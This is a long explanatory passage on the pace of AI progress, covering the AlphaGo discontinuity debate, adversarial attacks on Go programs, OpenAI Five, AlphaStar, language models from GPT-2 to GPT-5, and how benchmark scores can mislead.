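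Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, argues that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with only a small amount of new technology. Its developers already had most of what they needed, including tree search, convolutional networks and fast chips. But a program with most of AlphaGo's components was still much weaker than AlphaGo. If that is common, steady progress in AI research could still produce sudden jumps in what AI can do.

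Christiano replies that very few people had been trying to build strong Go programs. DeepMind used more researchers and computing power than anyone before it, so it could quickly make improvements that a busier field would already have made one at a time. As Alexander recounts, Christiano expects far fewer such surprises if companies invest hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI, because they will search hard for every useful improvement.

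Chess gives Christiano some support. Many more people worked on chess programs than on Go programs, over a long period, and AI Impacts found no jump in chess program ratings equal to more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. But investment isn't the only difference between the two games. Chess programs already had good ways of scoring positions, so neural networks had less to add than in Go.

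Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a different objection in a comment that Alexander quotes. Progress with Monte Carlo tree search had stalled, and as late as 2021 programs that relied on it alone were still far weaker than human champions. Gwern's view implies that more money for the old method would not have been enough, and that a trend continues only if somebody finds a new method when the old one stops improving. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the new method had to produce a jump. The small teams behind Zen and darkfmcts3 were already adding neural networks to their programs. Without DeepMind, they would probably have risen through the professional ranks more slowly and in public view.

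DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,144, the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later at 3,739, and one that beat leading professionals online about nine or ten months later at 4,858. The rating rose by roughly 120 points a month in both intervals, which suggests that progress inside DeepMind was fast and fairly steady, even though outsiders saw a jump. This evidence is limited, because it covers only three versions, they ran on different hardware, and ratings based largely on games between programs may overstate the gains.

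The evidence fits Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo somewhat better, but he gave it after the event. It would have helped a forecaster in 2014 only if they had known that a large company was about to start working on Go. Yudkowsky did not foresee the result either, and has written that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. The two have since made competing forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

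Their disagreement matters for current AI mainly because companies now spend enormous sums on it. If Christiano is right, jumps like AlphaGo's should be rare in the abilities that customers pay for, though they could still happen in narrow tasks that few people have worked on.

### Amateurs who beat superhuman programs

Researchers later found a serious weakness in programs of this type. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's and normally beats the best professionals. The new program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

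Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, and lost a large number of stones at once. A competent human would normally notice the danger.

People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program online. It also worked against other leading programs, which suggests the weakness is not limited to KataGo. Nobody outside DeepMind can check whether AlphaGo has the same weakness, because the company has not released the program.

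KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested that repair and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably used variations of the same ring.

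These programs are still superhuman in the usual sense that they beat the best people in normal games, where both sides play the kinds of positions that came up in training. An opponent who looks for positions unlike those can lead the programs into mistakes that a strong human would not make. This weakness matters little in a game, but much more when AI is used in security or other work where someone may deliberately try to make it fail.

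The attacks also show a limit of Elo ratings, which assume that strength runs along a single scale. An amateur can beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who would easily beat the amateur. Grace used a similar chain of results to date superhuman Go to 2017. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie, so she reasoned that it would also beat Ke more than half the time if the earlier version could win more than 11% of its games against him. The date is probably right for ordinary play, but the reasoning works only when no player has weaknesses that particular opponents can exploit.

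## OpenAI Five and the video game Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game that Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five act at the same time and see only the areas around their own characters and buildings, whereas Go players take turns and see the whole board. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who collects gold, buys equipment and fights. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, the program OpenAI built to play the game, beat the reigning world champions, OG, in April 2019.

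Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the game with chess and Go:

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | About 80 | About 150 | About 20,000 for each hero |
| Possible actions at each decision | About 35 | About 250 | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |
| Numbers needed to describe what a player sees | About 1,000 | About 6,000 | About 16,000 |
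| Hidden information | None | None | Most of the map |
| Players on each side | 1 | 1 | 5 |

These numbers overstate how much harder Dota is. The action count includes the many ways of aiming each action. In the games against OG, the program had on average only about eight basic actions to choose from at a time. When it announced the system in June 2018, OpenAI acknowledged that most single actions in Dota have little effect, while almost every move in Go matters strategically (OpenAI, 2018).

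Hidden information and delayed results are more serious problems. A team has to guess where its opponents are and what they plan to do. If it gathers gold instead of fighting, it may not find out for many minutes whether that was a good decision.

### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five uses a neural network to choose actions, without searching through possible continuations as AlphaGo did before each move. The network receives about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of each visible character, and chooses an action 7.5 times a second.

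The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some numbers forward from each step to the next as a memory. This lets it account for things that are no longer visible, such as an enemy who has walked out of view. Most of its 159 million weights are in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of recurrent layer that learns what to keep and what to discard. Five copies of the network, all with the same weights, control the five heroes.

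The network started with random weights and learned by repeating four steps:

1. **Play.** It played thousands of games at once, 80% of them against its newest version and 20% against older ones. Without the older opponents, it could have forgotten how to beat strategies that its newest version no longer used.
2. **Score.** The program gave each hero points for winning and for smaller successes along the way.
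3. **Compare.** The network also predicted how many points it would collect from each situation. If an action led to more points than predicted, training made that action more likely, and if it led to fewer, less likely.
4. **Limit the change.** One lucky game could otherwise change the network's behaviour too much. With the limit OpenAI used, an update stopped encouraging an action with a 10% probability once that probability reached 12%.

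The last two steps describe proximal policy optimisation, a general reinforcement learning method that researchers published in 2017.

Researchers call the points for smaller successes a shaped reward. If the program had rewarded only wins, the network would have had to work out which of 20,000 decisions had won the game. OpenAI gave each hero 5 points for a win, 6 when the team destroyed an important enemy building called a barracks, and 0.006 for each unit of gold. A hero lost 1 point for dying. OpenAI then subtracted the other team's average score. Heroes earn much more late in the game, so OpenAI also reduced all rewards by 40% for each ten minutes played, except the one for winning. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3 points.

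To encourage teamwork, OpenAI mixed each hero's own score with the team average:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own score + τ × team average

OpenAI called τ, the weight given to the team's average reward, "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. If τ is 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others receive 0.06 each. If τ is 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low value, so that each hero could learn basic skills from its own results, and raised it to 1 during training.

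Valve often changes the rules of Dota, and OpenAI kept adding features to its program. To avoid restarting training each time, the researchers developed a method they called surgery. When they added a new input, they set all of its weights to zero, so at first the network behaved exactly as before. Training then adjusted those weights if the input was useful. The researchers used surgery more than twenty times, and they moved the program to a new version of the game eight days before it played OG.

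Training lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and ran for about 180 days of that time. By the match against OG, training had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. This figure covers only the updates to the weights, which Berner and colleagues estimate made up roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on playing the practice games. OpenAI (2019) put the total experience at about 45,000 years of Dota.

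### Wins and losses

OpenAI began with a simpler version of the game that had one player on each side. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the program barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester on 8 July 2017. A month later it beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, and Sumail, the leading one-on-one player, 6–0, although Sumail won two of three games against the previous day's version. On 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 at The International, the game's annual world championship.

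PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* described the one-on-one match as heavily simplified and credited the program's win to its inhuman reflexes. It reacted in 67 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person. Visitors to the tournament played more than 1,000 games against the program and found several ways to beat it. One was to lure crowds of minor computer-controlled fighters into chasing the player around the map until the program's defensive tower fell. These players won by creating situations unlike those in the program's training, as amateurs later did against Go programs.

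The next table gives the results that Berner and colleagues list for the five-player game. Some of the early matches used simplified rules.

| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4 | 0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese professionals, at The International | 0 | 2 |
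| October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | Members of the public, online | 7,215 | 42 |

The loss on 5 August came after the audience chose a deliberately bad set of heroes for the program. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began.

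OpenAI Five lost to two human teams at The International in 2018. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had removed a major simplification of the rules less than a week before the first match, but it did not blame the defeats on this. Engadget's *AI isn't good enough to beat the best 'Dota 2' players* (2018) contrasted the result with AlphaGo's and concluded that people were still on top in Dota, "for now, at least". OpenAI Five beat the world champions less than eight months after these defeats.

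The public games tested whether people could find weaknesses in OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them, but in 3,140 of its wins the human team quit before the end. It won 99.0% of the remaining games. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, but they won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. People had only four days to look for weaknesses, and they could not continue afterward because OpenAI retired the program from competition.

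### What the result showed about scale

An existing method worked when OpenAI's researchers gave it enough computing power, though they had expected a game this long to require new ideas, such as programs that set themselves intermediate goals. In a comment on the 2018 announcement, Gwern listed the techniques OpenAI had not used, including tree search and imitation of human players, and called the system "incredibly simple". Altman wrote in his anniversary essay for OpenAI that the 2017 one-on-one result was one of several that convinced the company to use far more computing power.

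Berner and colleagues tested whether the method could really learn from distant results. Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later rewards. If each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, the program looks ahead over a horizon of roughly

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. With γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. The researchers took a skilled version of the network and trained it further with horizons of up to 12 minutes. Its win rate rose, although the gains became smaller as the horizon grew.

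The shaped reward also helped, because it gave the network frequent feedback during a long game. In a small experiment that based the reward only on winning or losing, the network still learned to beat a hand-scripted program, though much more slowly. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for that program and 254 for the version that beat OG. On this scale, a player rated about 8 points higher wins 80% of games. The known method could learn a long task from the final result alone, but nobody showed that it could reach a professional level that way.

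OpenAI attributed the improvement between August 2018 and April 2019 to eight times more training compute, but it had also changed the program. Three days after the second defeat, it doubled the size of the LSTM, which more than tripled the number of weights. It also added new inputs and let the network control more actions. In the later matches, each side mostly chose its own heroes, while OpenAI had not chosen the line-ups at The International. The choice of heroes can't fully explain the improvement, because OpenAI Five later won three games with line-ups from The International, though against different teams.

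After the match with OG, the researchers trained a new network from scratch, using the final design throughout. Training took 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much as the original, and the new network won more than 98% of games against the old one. Computing power made the first success possible, and what the researchers learned along the way let them train a better network with much less of it.

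### Restrictions and practice

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. This allowed about 4.9 million possible match-ups between two teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion with all the heroes. OG therefore had to play a much narrower game than the one it had mastered, although its players knew the 17 heroes well.

Berner and colleagues argue that more heroes would not have been a great obstacle. In an experiment covering early training, using 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI tried to expand the full system to 25 heroes, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players in several weeks and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The attempt with 25 heroes is more relevant to the win over OG, because the early experiment stopped far below professional skill.

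The program also had the advantage of reading game data directly and seeing everything available to its team at once, while a person has to look around the map and click on characters for details. OpenAI used data instead of screen images partly because processing images in every practice game would have taken many times more computing power. The final program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to human speed, so reflexes explain less of its success than they did in the one-on-one game. Its teamwork is harder to compare with people's, because five copies of one network with almost identical information have less need to communicate. The program also used hand-written rules to choose which equipment to buy and which abilities to improve.

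OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, which no person could do. Human players learn from one another, and with at least 500,000 people playing at any moment, they collectively gain at least 500,000 years of experience every year. But each professional sees only a tiny part of it. OpenAI Five also used its practice inefficiently. When the researchers trained on each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long, and using it eight times could prevent the network from learning to play competently. Needing so much practice limits the method to tasks that a computer can simulate with little computing power or that people can safely repeat many times.

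A network trained on Dota could play only Dota, though its skill carried over to some new situations within the game, such as playing alongside human teammates, which it had never done in training. In 2018 OpenAI hoped that programs able to master complex video games would be highly general, and said that it would ultimately judge the project by its use in real-world tasks. OpenAI also used the training software to train a robotic hand to turn a block, but with a separate network and a simulation of the hand.

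### AlphaStar and StarCraft II

At about the same time, DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Like Dota 2, StarCraft II has hidden information, fast decisions and long matches, but it has no team of five to coordinate. Speed of control matters more than in Dota 2 because each player commands a whole army. *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, a 2018 blog post, put top StarCraft professionals at 150 to 300 actions a minute. OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 in mid-2018.

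According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both used an LSTM to deal with hidden information and learned by comparing actual rewards with predicted ones. But AlphaStar relied more on human games. In training, DeepMind gave it statistics from recorded matches to guide decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings, while OpenAI used hand-written rules for similar choices. AlphaStar also trained in a league of different programs, some of which learned specifically to beat certain others. During training, the part of its network that predicted success received information about the whole game, including information hidden from the part that chose actions.

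According to OpenAI, AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private by April 2019 but lost its live match against one. Later that year, DeepMind claimed in a paper that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of StarCraft II's public rankings. AlphaStar is further evidence that reinforcement learning can handle long games with hidden information. But it used human data and a more elaborate form of practice, so it is less direct evidence than OpenAI Five that simple self-play is enough.

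### How a gap between milestones looked in 2018

In late 2018, after the defeats at The International and before the win over OG, Tobias Baumann argued in *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) that AI was not advancing fast enough to produce AGI within ten years. He did not mention Dota, but wrote that some people had considered AlphaGo ground-breaking, and that more than two years had passed and "there haven't been comparable breakthroughs since then". If AGI were close, he would expect ground-breaking results all the time. Based on this and other arguments, including the steady improvement of most technologies, he put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%.

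Baumann measured the gap from AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016. If he had started from AlphaZero, which mastered three games with one method in December 2017, the gap would have been only about a year. He had reason to exclude AlphaZero, which trained separately for each game, because he was looking for a program that could play many games well after training on just one. The win over OG would not have met that standard either.

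The significance of a gap of two and a half years depends on how often we expect breakthroughs. If they happen at random, at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rate × t). A gap this long has a probability of about 43% at one breakthrough every three years and 78% at one every ten, so it would favour the slower rate by less than two to one. But if AGI within ten years required two breakthroughs a year, as Baumann's "all the time" might suggest, the probability would be below 1%. His argument therefore depends mostly on AGI requiring breakthroughs that often, and he gave little evidence that it does.

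Public milestones also leave out progress that companies have not yet shown. OpenAI Five had already beaten Team Lithium 3–0 in private in October 2018, around the time Baumann was writing. Because OpenAI Five was one narrow system, that win is only weak evidence about his overall forecast, which runs until late 2028.

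## Language models from GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web, but it could also write stories, answer questions, summarise articles and translate a little (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

### How next-word training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the model's probability for a whole text:

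p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next in real text. The error for a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The error is 0.15 if the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, and 2 if it gave 25%. To write new text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

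GPT-2 and its successors use a kind of neural network called a transformer. For each token, a transformer calculates how relevant every earlier token is and draws most of its information from the most relevant ones. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", this lets the network connect "it" with the trophy.

A model can learn other tasks by predicting words, because web text contains examples of those tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) quotes a passage from GPT-2's training data in which a man complains about the word "perfume" and says the French word, "parfum", is better. A model that can translate "perfume" into French will predict "parfum" better than one that can't. Radford and colleagues guessed that a large enough model would learn many tasks this way, so they tested GPT-2 on tasks without training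 it specifically for them.

GPT-2 set a record of 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. People score above 92%. GPT-2 wrote coherent text for a page or more, though OpenAI noted that some of its stories had fires burning under water. It was far behind specialised systems at translation and summarisation.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model, without any change to its weights. If the prompt lists some English words with their French translations and ends with an English word, the most likely continuation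 is that word's French translation. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually trained a separate version of a model for each language test, using thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 often did worse than those versions, but it could attempt all the tests with a single network. That makes it better evidence of broad progress than AlexNet or OpenAI Five, which could each do only one task.

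### Instructions and reasoning

GPT-3 continued text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Given a question, it might continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
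2. **Comparisons.** The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation for this, the same method that trained OpenAI Five.

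The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both had 175 billion weights. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, so size alone did not determine how useful they found a model.

Some benchmark scores fell during this training, although changes to the method recovered most of the loss. Benchmarks poorly reflected what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues found that 46% of customers' prompts asked the model to write something, while less than 20% involved question answering or classification, which most benchmarks tested.

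The next large change came in September 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer. The model became better at correcting mistakes, breaking problems into simpler steps and trying a different approach when one failed.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American secondary-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score to 83%. Scores also rose when o1 spent longer on each problem, so companies could now improve results by using more computing power after training as well as during it.

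These were OpenAI's own figures, but a tester at the newsletter Understanding AI also noticed a large improvement. The newsletter's article *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* reports that it was surprisingly hard to write puzzles that o1 couldn't solve, and attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning. The gains varied by task. In OpenAI's comparison, people strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some writing tasks.

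### When models passed the human scores

The table follows four benchmarks from their launch until a model passed the score their designers or users took as human level.

| Benchmark | Launched | Best score at launch | Human reference | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | December 2020 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | 89.8% | December 2023 or September 2024 |
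| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | About 39% | About 70% | September 2024 |

GLUE combines nine tests of English, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured a human score of 87.1 using online workers who had seen 20 examples of each task. Models had often trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT, a leading Google model, to 500 examples per task, its score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. They called their human score conservative, but a model passed it in less than two months. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, report a model score of 88.4 by early July.

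Researchers built SuperGLUE as a harder replacement for GLUE. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a Microsoft model first passed the human score on 29 December 2020, by 89.9 to 89.8. People still did better on five of the eight tasks. The model's average was higher mainly because it led by about nine points on one reading test.

A lead of 0.1 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that some of the human results came from only 100 questions per task, with five workers voting on each answer. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on 100 questions is three percentage points.

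*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) goes further and puts people back ahead of a later version of DeBERTa, by 88.7 to 87.6. It uses a geometric mean, which penalises very low scores more than an ordinary average does. People lead only when this mean includes two extra diagnostic tests, and DeBERTa leads by 89.9 to 89.1 on the eight official tasks alone. The fairest conclusion is that DeBERTa roughly matched briefly trained workers.

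*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a much broader test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing scores 25%. Online workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and a smaller model trained on other question-answering tests scored 48.9%.

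Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert figure of 89.8% using 95th-percentile scores from real test-takers where available and educated guesses elsewhere. No single person would be that good in all 57 subjects, so this standard is far more demanding than GLUE's.

The best scores rose steadily. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, already above an expert forecast for June 2023. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. Google claimed 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, but the model generated 32 answers to each question. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3% with one answer per question in September 2024. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a curve to the best scores and estimated that they would level off at about 94%. A limit below 100% would be expected if some of the questions or their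 listed answers are faulty.

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search. In the original study, skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 of the better questions. According to OpenAI, o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, and was the first model to beat the PhD experts the company had recruited.

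Those experts scored about 70%. Experts who helped build GPQA had scored 81% on the same questions, but that figure is inflated because the designers had selected questions partly because experts got them right. An early version of o3, o1's successor, passed this higher score in December 2024 with 87.7%. The date when models overtook experts therefore shifts by only three months depending on which human score is used.

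Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, was meant to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. Specialists wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. In early 2025 the best models scored under 10% on the full set, and by September 2026 the best score on the text-only set was 61.4%.

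About 14% of the questions in the full set include pictures, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But a model that got 61.4% of the other questions right would score about 53% on the full set even if it got every picture question wrong. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't come from the difference between the two sets.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A model may have seen a test's questions during training. Many MMLU questions came from free practice exams on the web, where companies also collect training text. Developers have known about this problem since at least GPT-2. Radford and colleagues found *The Jungle Book*, which one of their tests used, in that model's training data and switched to other questions. Brown and colleagues checked whether such overlap affected GPT-3's scores and found little effect on most tests, but possible inflation on a few.

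In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked more directly whether models had memorised GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. They wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty, called GSM1k, which no model could have seen. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. The leading models dropped little or not at all, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

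This finding resembles the result for the new ImageNet photographs, where scores fell but the progress was real. But the finding here covers only one test, and a company could still train a model on problems very similar to those in a benchmark without copying any.

Comparing a model with weak test-takers can also make it look better than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez found that this figure seemed to be based on people who took the exam in February. Many of them had already failed in July, and they scored well below other candidates.

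| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, as reported | About 90th | |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 could write like a lawyer. Even after the correction, GPT-4 improved on the previous model. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, and comparing them with a different group of people doesn't change either score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but criticised how the researchers graded the essays, so the exact size of the gain is less certain.

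The third problem is faulty tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real programming tasks from public software projects and runs tests on its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also reported faulty tests that year in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

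A test that rejects correct solutions lowers a model's score, which can make progress look smaller, but it can reward memory too. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a test accepts only the programmers' original solution, a model that remembers it passes, while one that solves the problem in its own way fails. Once models can solve most of the fair problems, further gains in score may come largely from memory.

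Earlier gains are harder to explain in this way. The best score with GPT-4o was 33% in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% in November 2025. Even without the 82 faulty problems, the score must have risen by more than 30 points. The audit does not establish how much of that rise came from contamination.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine two of these problems in a formula for how well one question distinguishes between models:

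usefulness = φ(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the question's difficulty matches the best models' ability. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully anticipated. As models improve, easy questions stop being useful, and writing hard new ones requires experts, who are scarce. The formula is theoretical, and Esposito and Zhang do not use it to estimate how much any real score is inflated.

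### Did new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion weights could hardly do simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at that size. If such jumps are common, nobody can predict the next model's abilities by extending a trend from smaller ones.

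MMLU seemed to be another example. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The three smaller versions, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion weights, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9%.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule often creates the apparent jump in ability as models grow. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, digit by digit, the improvement became smooth.

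The reason is the same arithmetic as in Todd's example of a twenty-step task. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and the steps are independent, its chance of a correct answer is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Whole problem correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
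| F | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per step rises by about ten points each time, but the last column barely changes from A to C and then jumps by more than 55 points from E to F.

MMLU questions need only one letter as an answer, but a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. A model might raise that option's probability from 10% to 30% and still get no credit, because a wrong option has 35%. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that scores depended on more than size. A model with 60 million weights, trained on other question-answering tests, scored about 29%, better than the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3.

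Schaeffer and colleagues make a strong case that many jumps reflect the scoring rule. But people often need the whole answer to be right, so for a user the jump in the last column is real. The smooth trend helps researchers make predictions only if they measure accuracy per step in advance and know how many steps the task needs.

It may also help explain why AI often seems to go from useless to excellent within a couple of years, as Todd describes. Some of these changes probably came from steady progress that the usual measures did not show until late.

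### Claims that progress had stalled

In late 2024 several major news organisations, including *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg, published stories suggesting that AI progress was slowing. The main reason was that training larger models on more text seemed to bring smaller gains than before. Chatbots also still made obvious mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

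Some of these stories appeared within a day of OpenAI announcing o3 on 20 December, little more than three months after o1. The best earlier models had solved about 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI reported 25% for o3. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, later measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI released, which was still a large improvement.

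Even if the stories were right about training on text, they could have given the wrong impression of overall progress, because reinforcement learning had become a second source of gains. Krakauer compared models on five benchmarks and found that improvement sped up around the middle of 2024, when reasoning models began to appear, although only 19 models had results on all five. Progress also became less uniform across benchmarks. One common factor explained 92% of the differences in scores on four benchmarks among models from early 2023 to early 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward. The later figure comes from just four models.

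People again claimed that progress had stalled when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found it disappointing, and some asked for the previous model back, largely because they preferred its personality. In *The New York Times*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-5 showed making models bigger was no longer working well. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

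GPT-5 was disappointing compared with o3, but it was a large improvement on GPT-4. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reported about 86% for GPT-5 and 83% for the released version of o3, which was only four months older. The test has 198 questions, so a difference that small could easily be chance. GPT-4 had scored about 39%, but OpenAI had released several models in between, so users had already seen most of the improvement before GPT-5. Only one major release came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that change seemed more dramatic.

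GPT-5 was also a weak test of Marcus's claim about size, because OpenAI designed it to be efficient and did not greatly scale it up. He was right that it fell well short of AGI and that past gains from scale do not guarantee future ones. He had made a similar argument in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", before GPT-4 and the reasoning models were released.

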